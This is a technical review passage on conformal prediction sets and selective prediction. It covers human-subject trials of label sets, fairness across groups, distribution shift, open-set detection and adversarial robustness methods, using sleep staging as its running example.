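These explanations can require larger sets. On a collection of bird photographs, CHiQPM named the right species 85.3% of the time, close to the 86.6% of an unrestricted network. At 90% coverage, its sets averaged 1.73 labels, compared with 1.32 for a simple threshold on the same network's scores. At 95% coverage, the averages were 9.05 and 2.41. A higher coverage target requires the method to include classes that share fewer features, and there are many more of these. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that the species in each set resembled one another more than in sets from other methods. This comparison used recorded traits of the birds, so it does not show whether the explanations help a birdwatcher.

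No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have tested directly whether people understand what a label set means. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that it is still unclear how sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty. Experiments such as those in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) and *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) measured how well people performed with sets, but people can choose the right label from a list without knowing why each label is there. Researchers could test understanding directly by showing technicians the set {wake, N1} and asking how likely N1 is, then telling them how low the N1 threshold was and asking again.

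## Whether people decide better with label sets

A list of candidates might help someone choose the right label even if it explains little about the model. In the experiments with compulsory shortlists, people did best when they had to choose from the list, but most professionals would be free to choose a label outside it. Other researchers have tested sets that people can ignore, mostly with lay participants recruited online.

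### Conformal sets compared with lists of three

Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomised trial and registered its hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They recruited 450 people and assigned each to one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph that appeared for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most probable labels, and 50 saw a conformal set.

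The researchers gave both kinds of list the same coverage on calibration data and told participants the coverage. They did not show participants the model's scores or its ranking of the labels. Participants could choose any label and learned the correct answer after each choice.

| | Photographs | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Model's top label correct | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
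| Average size of conformal sets | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Coverage of conformal sets on test data | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Coverage of lists of three on test data | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Effect of conformal sets, compared with no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Effect of conformal sets, compared with lists of three | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Each effect is the difference in average accuracy divided by the typical spread between participants. People were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of three on every task. On the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three. Coverage cannot explain the difference, because the lists of three contained the right label slightly more often. Contrary to their plan, the researchers replaced an unsuitable dataset and used a simpler significance test, but these changes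 seem unlikely to explain a consistent result across three tasks.

Conformal sets did not reliably save time. People finished the names task significantly faster with them than with no help or with lists of three, but the other differences in time were not significant. On the emotions task, people without help were the fastest.

The researchers recorded how often participants chose a label from the list, but did not ask how confident they were. With conformal sets, participants chose from the list 95%, 92% and 99% of the time on the three tasks, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the varying size of the sets may have shown people when to trust them. However, the match between these averages does not show that people chose a label outside the list when the list omitted the correct one.

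People with conformal sets were more accurate than the model's top label only on the photographs. On the emotions, the model alone was right 67.2% of the time, eight percentage points more than people who had its help. These people must have missed the right emotion in at least a third of the sets that contained it. Unlike the model for photographs, the models for emotions and names had been trained on examples from the same collections as the test questions, which probably gave them an advantage over participants, who had only 20 practice questions.

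### Ordinary and corrupted photographs

The benefit was less consistent in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, where Zhang and colleagues recruited 600 people to label photographs from ImageNet. Participants could search for and choose any of 1,000 labels. A quarter had no help from the model. The others saw the model's top label with its softmax score, its top ten labels with their scores, or a conformal set with a target coverage of 95%, ordered by the model's confidence but without scores.

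Each person labelled 16 photographs. Four were ordinary, and the researchers had corrupted the other twelve with severe blur, snow or frost. They balanced the selection between photographs that were easy and hard for the model, and between those with shorter and longer label sets. They also removed photographs with many surrounding objects, for which several labels might have been especially suitable.

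Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top label, 64% with ten labels and 66% with sets. The advantage of sets varied greatly between kinds of photograph. On hard ordinary photographs with shorter sets, averaging 8 labels, people were right 74% of the time with sets, 65% with ten labels and 56% with one, although the uncertainty intervals overlapped. Where the sets averaged about 50 labels, accuracy with sets fell to 53%.

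On easy corrupted photographs, people were right about 80% of the time with sets, 86% with ten labels and 90% with one. All three displays always contained the right label for these photographs, so the longer lists may have been distracting. The scores shown in the ten-label and one-label displays could also have helped people choose.

The results for hard corrupted photographs depend heavily on how often each display contained the right label:

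| Display | Shorter sets: contained the truth | Shorter sets: people correct | Longer sets: contained the truth | Longer sets: people correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| Top label | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
| Ten labels | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

Sets averaging 30 labels nearly doubled people's accuracy compared with no help, while sets averaging 91 labels made almost no difference. People still did much better with the longer sets than with ten labels, but mainly because the ten labels usually omitted the right one and seem to have misled them.

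Each half of this table is based on only ten photographs. The uncertainty intervals allow for differences between participants but not between photographs. Without help, people were more than twice as accurate on the photographs with longer sets, although longer sets should indicate harder inputs. This suggests that the choice of photographs affected the results considerably.

Participants took about 20 minutes on average, slightly longer with ten labels or sets than with one label or no help. Zhang and colleagues did not measure confidence in each answer, but they asked how much people would pay to have the same display in another round. The averages were $1.84 for ten labels, $1.78 for sets and $1.70 for the top label, too close to show that people valued one display more than another. Jessica Hullman, whose laboratory ran the study, concluded in a blog post that sets add little on ordinary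 photographs and slightly improve accuracy on corrupted ones.

Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) had earlier combined label sets with deferral. Their system leaves a decision to the expert when it predicts that the expert will be more accurate, and gives conformal sets for the other inputs. According to Zhang and colleagues, participants who saw sets reported more trust in the predictions, and found them more useful, than participants who saw only the top label. But with 15 people per group, the study was probably too small to detect a difference in accuracy.

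Cresswell and colleagues add that Babbar and colleagues chose the photographs by hand, to highlight cases where the top label was wrong or where deferral had made the remaining sets smaller. This selection favours sets over the top label and invalidates the coverage guarantee. Babbar and colleagues' study therefore gives some evidence about what people like, but little about whether sets help them decide better.

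### Labels, set size and model accuracy

A conformal set could help people decide because it lists plausible labels, because its size shows how difficult the input is, or because the model behind it is accurate. Cresswell and colleagues attribute the advantage of conformal sets over lists of three labels to the sets being smaller and to the information in their varying size. Their trial could not separate these two causes.

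Some of the improvement with conformal sets may also come simply from seeing the model's first choice when it is probably right. When the model is confident, a conformal set often contains only its top label, while a three-label list shows that label beside two others without indicating which one the model ranks first. Consistent with this explanation, sets helped most when they contained one label.

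Another experiment on the emotion task supports this explanation. Cresswell and colleagues kept the model and the target coverage but used a less refined conformal method, which raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77. People's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. They did about equally well with both methods on sets of the same size, but the less refined method produced fewer sets with one label.

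This limits how far the trial's results apply to SCRIB, which accepts single labels without human review. A technician would see only the sets with several labels, where the improvement in the trial was smaller.

There is less evidence that people use set size as a signal of difficulty. People who saw label sets took longer on inputs with larger sets, but people who saw no sets also took longer on those inputs and were less accurate on them. Many of the same inputs seem to be hard for both people and models, so the longer times do not show that people responded to set size.

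Cresswell and colleagues repeated the photograph task with a weaker model, which was right 61.1% of the time instead of 83.3%. Switching to the better model helped people given conformal sets much more than people given lists of three, although coverage rose by a similar amount for both. The better model also returned more single labels, so the experiment changed set size and model accuracy together. For some objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people tended to do worse with sets than without help.

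Separating the causes would require more comparison groups. One group could see only the number of candidates. Another could see the candidates mixed with enough other labels to keep every list the same length. A third could see the model's top label when the model is confident and a message that it is unsure otherwise. Testing every group with two models would show how much the results depend on the model.

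### Which groups gain

Average accuracy can improve even when some groups gain nothing. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested for this in a second preregistered trial, with 600 people. Participants identified someone's occupation from a photograph or a short biography, or recognised the emotion in a recorded voice. The researchers grouped the people in the data, not the participants, using four age categories for the photographs and comparing women and men in the other two tasks.

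For each task, a quarter of the participants had no help, and the others saw one of three kinds of label set, all designed for 90% coverage. "Ordinary" sets came from a conformal method with one cut-off for everyone. "Equal-coverage" sets used a separate cut-off for each group, which many researchers consider the fair approach. "Average-size" sets used a single probability threshold, which the researchers set by choosing a target for the average number of labels.

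The table shows how much each kind of set multiplied the odds of a correct answer, compared with no help. For someone who would be right 60% of the time without help, a multiplier of 1.34 raises accuracy to about 67%, and a multiplier of 0.91 lowers it to about 58%.

| Task | Group | Ordinary sets | Equal-coverage sets | Average-size sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Younger | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.19 |
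| | Middle | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.12 |
| | Older | 1.08 | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| | Age unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| Biographies | Women | 1.46 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| | Men | 1.63 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| Voices | Women | 1.34 | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| | Men | 1.36 | 1.12 | 1.30 |

With ordinary sets, participants improved most on photographs of younger people, the group for which the model was already most accurate. Equal coverage widened the gap between groups on all three tasks. The ratio between the largest and smallest multipliers rose from 1.26 to 1.51 on the photographs, from 1.12 to 1.33 on the biographies, and from 1.01 to 1.28 on the voices. The apparent harm to the older group was not statistically significant by itself, but the wider gap on every task makes chance a less likely explanation.

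Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues attribute this to set size. To equalise coverage, a method must add labels for groups that are hard for the model and can remove them for groups that are easy. On the photographs, equalising coverage reduced the largest coverage gap from 11.4 to 2.6 percentage points, but increased the largest gap in average set size from 0.75 to 3.16 labels. Since people do better with smaller sets, the easier groups benefit most.

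They recommend equalising average set size, or the share of single-label sets, instead of coverage. Across the nine combinations of task and set type, differences in accuracy gains followed these two measures more closely than they followed coverage. But equal size is not always enough. For the biographies, average-size sets for women and men differed in mean size by only 0.01 labels, yet the multipliers were 1.91 and 1.42, as far apart as with equal coverage.

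Equalising set size can also leave a harder group with more sets that miss the right label. Participants in this trial could still choose a label outside the set, so the recommendation may not apply when experts must choose from within it.

### Hullman's doubts

Hullman's main objection is that nobody has defined the right way to use a set. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman and colleagues compare sets with calibrated probabilities. Someone who knows only those probabilities can calculate the expected loss of each action and choose the action with the lowest. A set does not show which of its labels are more probable, so this calculation requires further assumptions.

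A technician who sees the conformal set {wake, N1} at 90% coverage might treat the two labels as equally likely and give each a probability of 50%. A technician who knows that wake is three times as common as N1 might instead divide the 90% in that proportion, giving 67.5% to wake and 22.5% to N1. The first estimate is close to the scores for input A and the second to those for input C, but both inputs get the same set, so the technician cannot tell which estimate to use. The clearest rule for acting on a set is the cautious one from Kiyani and colleagues, but it suits only people who want to limit their worst loss.

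In the Zhang study, about 39% of participants with label sets said they looked at the suggestions first, then judged them against the photograph. About 23% said they formed their own idea first, then checked whether it was listed.

The value of a set also depends on what the person knows. If the person has no information beyond the model's, Hullman and colleagues expect automation to give the best decisions, which fits the results for emotions and names. A doctor who has talked to the patient may know more than the model, but then the stated coverage doesn't account for everything the doctor knows. The trials with optional sets gave participants no such extra information, so they tested sets where there is the least reason to involve a person.

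Hullman and colleagues also object to judging decisions by accuracy alone. A doctor may be right to follow up a possible melanoma even if psoriasis is more likely and turns out to be the diagnosis. The two Cresswell trials counted every wrong label as equally bad. Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each answer was from the right label in a hierarchy of categories, but that distance reflects how similar the labels are rather than how much harm a mistake would do.

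In *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, Hullman nevertheless sees ways sets could help. A hurried doctor might notice a condition on the list that they would otherwise not have considered. A short list could also save attention when there are too many possibilities to check, and people who treat a high probability as certainty might take the alternatives more seriously if they saw them listed. But irrelevant labels could distract the doctor. The Zhang study offers some support for both possibilities, since accuracy with sets was higher on some hard photographs and lower on easy corrupted ones.

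The benefits so far are small. Hullman and colleagues reported that the largest advantage over lists of top labels was four percentage points, on corrupted photographs. When a reader worried that people would trust single-label sets too much, Hullman suggested that a system could hide them, but those were the sets that helped most in the first Cresswell trial.

### Rejections with and without candidates

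Lin and colleagues' claim is about inputs that the software has declined to label. None of these trials compared people given a rejection and a list of candidate labels with people given only the rejection, which would be the direct test. The trials' groups who got no help are a poor substitute for the second group because they did not know when the model was unsure, and knowing this might help by itself.

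Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, came closer. They asked 198 lay participants whether pictures from wildlife cameras contained an animal. A selective prediction system had deferred every picture, and the researchers chose pictures so that the model's label was right exactly half the time. Each participant saw 80 pictures, 20 with each of four messages. The last two figures below follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report:

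| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's label | about 56% |
| The model deferred, and its label | about 59% |

People were 3.5 points more accurate when told that the model had deferred, perhaps because they looked more carefully. Also showing them the model's label removed most of that gain. Without the deferral message, the label raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on pictures the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on pictures it had misclassified. Bondi and colleagues explain that people already tended to agree with the model where it was right, so the label could change more of their answers where it was wrong.

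This experiment does not test SCRIB's sets, because with two classes a set of both labels gives no more information than a bare rejection. Showing only the model's preferred label may also influence people more than showing several candidates in no particular order. The set {wake, N1}, for example, steers the technician away from REM without favouring either wake or N1. This could do harm if the stage is REM, and SCRIB does not limit how often its rejected sets omit the true label.

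### Clinicians

Professionals are harder to recruit for such experiments. Hullman wrote in a reply to a reader that a study of medical decisions would have been preferable to the image-labelling task, but that it is difficult to get access to physicians. The neurologist who rated SCRIB's sets did not make decisions with them. Bondi and colleagues also tested two wildlife experts. Both did better when they knew that the model had deferred, but two people are too few to establish a pattern.

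In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested bare rejections on 259 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have several of these at once, so the model makes a separate prediction for each.

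Each clinician first handled three cases without AI, then six with it. For those six, 125 clinicians saw all the model's predictions. For the other 134, the message "the model defers to you" replaced predictions that might mislead them. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose what to withhold, hiding every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The results below concern decisions for which the model's prediction was potentially harmful:

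| | No AI | All predictions shown | Harmful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but missed treatments remained 11 points higher. Clinicians had acknowledged beforehand that a deferral was not an opinion about the patient. They may still have taken it as a sign that the disease was absent, or paid more attention to the diseases whose predictions they could see. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could also have affected the comparison.

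In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians with no experience of decision-support tools, but by only 2 points among those with experience. Jabbour and colleagues caution that the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession. Clinicians rated cases slightly more difficult when the model withheld predictions, averaging 1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI and 1.20 with all predictions. The researchers did not report decision times or a direct measure of confidence.

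A rejection can therefore change decisions even when it names no diagnosis. Naming pneumonia as a candidate might remind a clinician to treat it or lead to unnecessary antibiotics, but this experiment tested neither effect.

People can also use a set without picking a single label from it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* describes interviews by Lu and co-authors in which clinicians said they could use sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment risky and to identify patients who should stay in hospital. These uses do not require an exact diagnosis, but omitting a dangerous condition from the set could cause serious harm.

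## Whether set size still warns on unfamiliar or manipulated inputs

Thresholds chosen on calibration data determine whether SCRIB sends an unusual recording to a technician. Lin and colleagues assume that new inputs are drawn independently from the same population as those data. If that is false, the limits on error no longer hold. An unfamiliar input, such as a recording from a loose electrode, can also get a confident but wrong label and no review.

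### New patients

In the main SCRIB experiments, the calibration and test halves contained stretches from the same sleepers. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues kept each patient's data in one half, or each recording's data where they could not identify patients. The table gives the average excess class error in percentage points:

| Dataset | SCRIB, random split | SCRIB, patients kept apart | Best competitor, patients kept apart |
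|---|---|---|---|
| ISRUC | 1.78 | 2.54 | 5.48 |
| Sleep-EDF | 0.89 | 7.45 | 9.93 |
| ECG | 0.90 | 2.55 | 7.71 |

SCRIB still came closest to the targets, but its lead on Sleep-EDF was no longer statistically significant.

Training had used most of the people, which left only 16 in ISRUC and 21 in Sleep-EDF to divide between the two halves. Stretches from one sleeper resemble one another, so a thousand stretches from ten people contain much less information than a thousand from different people. If ten people contribute 100 accepted N1 stretches each, and errors on the same person's stretches have a correlation of 0.1, the standard formula for clustered samples gives an effective sample size of 1,000/(1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 92 independent stretches. With a true error of 10%, the measured error has a standard deviation of about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 independent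 stretches.

This variation raises the average excess even if the average error meets the limit. A class with an error of 5% in one split and 15% in another meets a 10% limit on average, but its average excess is 2.5 points. The number of people cannot be the whole explanation, since Sleep-EDF had more people than ISRUC. Lin and colleagues report that the network's scores differed considerably between the two halves, and conclude that a few patients may not be enough to control the error in each class.

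Both halves still came from the same dataset, so this test does not cover a new hospital or new equipment. One way to prepare for such changes is to choose thresholds that work for every population within a certain distance of the calibration data. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests this on corrupted images. Allowing for more change kept coverage high, but the sets grew steeply and, in the extreme case, included every class.

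### Empty sets as a sign of novelty

Some inputs belong to none of the classes a classifier knows. Wang and Qiao (2022), in *Learning Acceptance Regions for Many Classes with Anomaly Detection*, give the example of a new virus strain, which most set classifiers would have to assign to a known strain. A set of known labels cannot contain the correct label for such an input. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) shows that the usual coverage guarantee therefore weakens as new classes become more likely. If 5% of inputs belong to new classes and the sets cover 90% of the others, overall coverage is 85.5%.

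An empty set could signal that no known class fits, but softmax scores seldom produce one for that reason. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the scores do not change if an unfamiliar input lowers every logit equally. For example, logits of 2.53, 2.44 and 0 give the scores of input A, and so do logits of −7.47, −7.56 and −10. Even when thresholds are high enough to allow empty sets, these sets go to inputs with evenly spread scores, such as B, and usually indicate doubt between known classes.

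Better class probabilities would not solve this. Take two equally common classes with one feature, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 around −1 in the first class and around 1 in the second. An alternative to comparing the classes is to give each one an acceptance region, which contains the inputs compatible with that class. If each region holds the central 95% of its class, the regions run from −2.96 to 0.96 and from −0.96 to 2.96:

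| Feature value | Probability of second class | Labels with probability of at least 0.25 | Labels whose region contains the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | both | both |
| 2 | 0.98 | second | second |
| 6 | 0.99999 | second | none |

The last input is five standard deviations from the nearest centre, but the second class is still about 160,000 times as probable as the first. The acceptance regions flag the input as unusual by giving it an empty set. They also give an empty set to the 2.5% of the second class with values above 2.96, so some false alarms are unavoidable.

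In 2018, Hechtlinger and co-authors built a region for each class from that class's density. Wang and Qiao object that this ignores where the other classes lie, which makes the label sets larger than necessary, and that densities are hard to estimate when there are many features. Their method learns the regions without estimating densities. For N1, it looks for a region that contains as few new, unlabelled inputs as possible while missing at most a chosen share of the N1 training examples. If the new inputs include an unknown class, leaving that class out makes the region smaller. A further penalty favours small regions. An input gets the label of every region it falls in, and it counts as ambiguous if it gets several labels and as an outlier if its set is empty.

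The method assumes that the features within each known class stay the same, so it does not account for new electrodes that change how N1 looks. It also needs a batch of new inputs to learn from. Inputs of a kind that first appears after training can still fall inside an existing region, particularly if they resemble a known class.

### Two harms from deliberate manipulation

Someone may also alter an input deliberately, with changes too small for a person to notice. This could produce a wrong single label that escapes review. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) reports tests on small photographs in which ordinary conformal sets with a target coverage of 90% contained the true label only about 30% of the time under attack. That figure covers sets of all sizes, so it does not show how many of the errors were single labels.

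Manipulation can also make the sets so large that reviewers cannot keep up. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that aim to enlarge the sets. Their attack on a network with an existing defence raised the average set size from 1.29 to 5.40 out of ten labels. Coverage stayed near 90% because they had altered the calibration images in the same way, so checking coverage alone would not have revealed the larger sets.

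Manipulation can also take the form of social pressure rather than small numerical changes. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) examines language models under unanimous pressure towards a wrong answer. With a 90% target and separate calibration for each model, coverage fell to between 61% and 74% for three of the four models and stayed near 90% for the fourth, Gemma.

### How wider thresholds protect coverage

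Gendler and colleagues protect against changes up to a chosen size, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixel values. If no permitted change can raise a label's conformal score by more than M, the method can add M to the cut-off. Then every true label that would have passed without the manipulation still passes, so coverage remains at least 90%.

M is generally unknown for a modern network. The researchers therefore make many copies of the input, add random noise to each and average the conformal scores. They convert the average with the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.84 into about 1. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a change of size δ to the input can raise the converted score by at most δ/σ.

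Suppose the averaged probabilities for A, B and C are the same as before and the original cut-off is again 0.82, so that a label needs a probability of 0.18. Adding δ/σ to the converted cut-off gives:

| δ/σ | Probability needed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | {wake, N1} | all three | {wake, N1} |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | {wake, N1} | all three | all three |
| 1 | 0.03 | all three | all three | all three |

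Every input gets the extra labels, even if no one has altered it. Stronger noise reduces δ/σ but makes the inputs harder to recognise. Gendler and colleagues found that networks that classify noisy inputs poorly often produce large, uninformative sets.

The original method also does not account for the error from averaging a limited number of noisy copies. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) corrects for this error and presents ways to make the sets smaller.

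### Protecting coverage at lower cost

Averaging over many noisy copies of each input is slow. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) presents RCP1, which uses one noisy copy and calibrates to a higher coverage instead. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, calibrating to 96.3% keeps coverage at or above 90% for any change to the input of size up to 0.25. With a large image network, RCP1 processed 5,000 images in under three minutes, while the method in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) needed almost six hours for sets of similar size.

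RCP1 protects coverage, but its sets are large. These are the results for unaltered ImageNet photographs with a smaller network and a coverage target of 90%:

| Largest change allowed for | Average set size | Sets with at most one label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 14 | 13.9% |
| 0.25 | 34 | 8.2% |
| 0.50 | 98 | 3.6% |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 0% |

If every set with more than one label is rejected, protecting against changes of up to 0.25 would send about 92% of these photographs to a person. These changes are tiny, since a change of 0.25 spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels alters each value by less than a thousandth of its range. A more accurate network would give smaller sets. RCP1's guarantee holds on average over the random noise, so an attacker who knew the noise in advance could defeat it.

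In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) avoid random noise by building networks whose outputs cannot change by more than the input does. This gives a usable M directly. Their method, lip-rcp, also protects coverage. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 0.02, it returned 111 labels on average and took 0.012 seconds per image. An earlier noise-based method returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.9 seconds. RCP1's 14 labels for changes of up to 0.06 look much better, but the two methods used different networks, and lip-rcp's guarantee does not depend on secret noise.

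Massena and colleagues also show how to keep ordinary, smaller sets and measure how far an attack could lower their coverage. Gendler and colleagues had proposed a lower bound on coverage under attack, but Massena and colleagues found an error in its proof, similar to overfitting. They instead use separate labelled examples and count how often the true label would stay in the set under every permitted change to the input. After a correction for chance, this count gives a lower bound on coverage that holds for all sizes of change at once.

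Another approach is to compute scores only from features that an attacker cannot change. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) applies this to detecting attacks on computer networks and aims for the exact guarantee of ordinary split conformal prediction. The guarantee depends on the program correctly identifying the unchangeable features from data. This approach is less suited to photographs, where an attacker can change any pixel.

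### Protecting set size

To keep label sets small under attack, Bao and colleagues train the network on images altered to enlarge its sets. Under their own attack, on ten classes of small photographs, the trained network averaged 3.11 labels per set, compared with 4.02 to 7.34 for five earlier defences. On unaltered photographs it averaged 1.24. With 100 classes, its advantage under attack almost disappeared, with an average of 32.07 labels compared with 32.30 for the best earlier defence.

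This training does not guarantee coverage when someone manipulates only the new inputs, as could happen in a hospital with unaltered calibration data.

### Protecting accepted labels

For a system that accepts single labels without review, the most relevant recent method is ProxC, from *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026). ProxC approves or rejects the network's top label rather than building a label set, and it limits how often it approves a label that manipulation has changed.

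The standard test for whether a label is stable runs the network on about 2,000 noisy copies of the input. ProxC replaces most of this work with a cheap check on one copy, for example whether the top score exceeds a cut-off. It sets the cut-off on unlabelled calibration data, with an allowance for the largest permitted change. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 0.14 and a 5% limit on wrongly approved changes, the results were:

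| Test | Labels approved | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Full test | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Cheap check only | 56.1% | 51 |
| Cheap check, then full test if it fails | 72.4% | 829 |

Fifty of the 51 runs are for choosing the label. The combined version accepts slightly more labels than the full test because the check that uses less compute accepts some that the full test would not.

The 5% limit applies to all inputs, not just approved ones. If ProxC approved 56.1% of inputs under attack, the attack could have changed up to 8.9% of the approved labels, and the share could be higher if ProxC approved fewer inputs.

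A stable label can also be wrong. With the full test, 56.1% of all images had a label that was both approved and correct, so about 20% of the approved labels were wrong without any attack. ProxC therefore limits only the error that manipulation adds to the approved labels. Zargarbashi and colleagues also note that the guarantee does not hold within each class, so in sleep staging the changed labels could occur mostly in N1.
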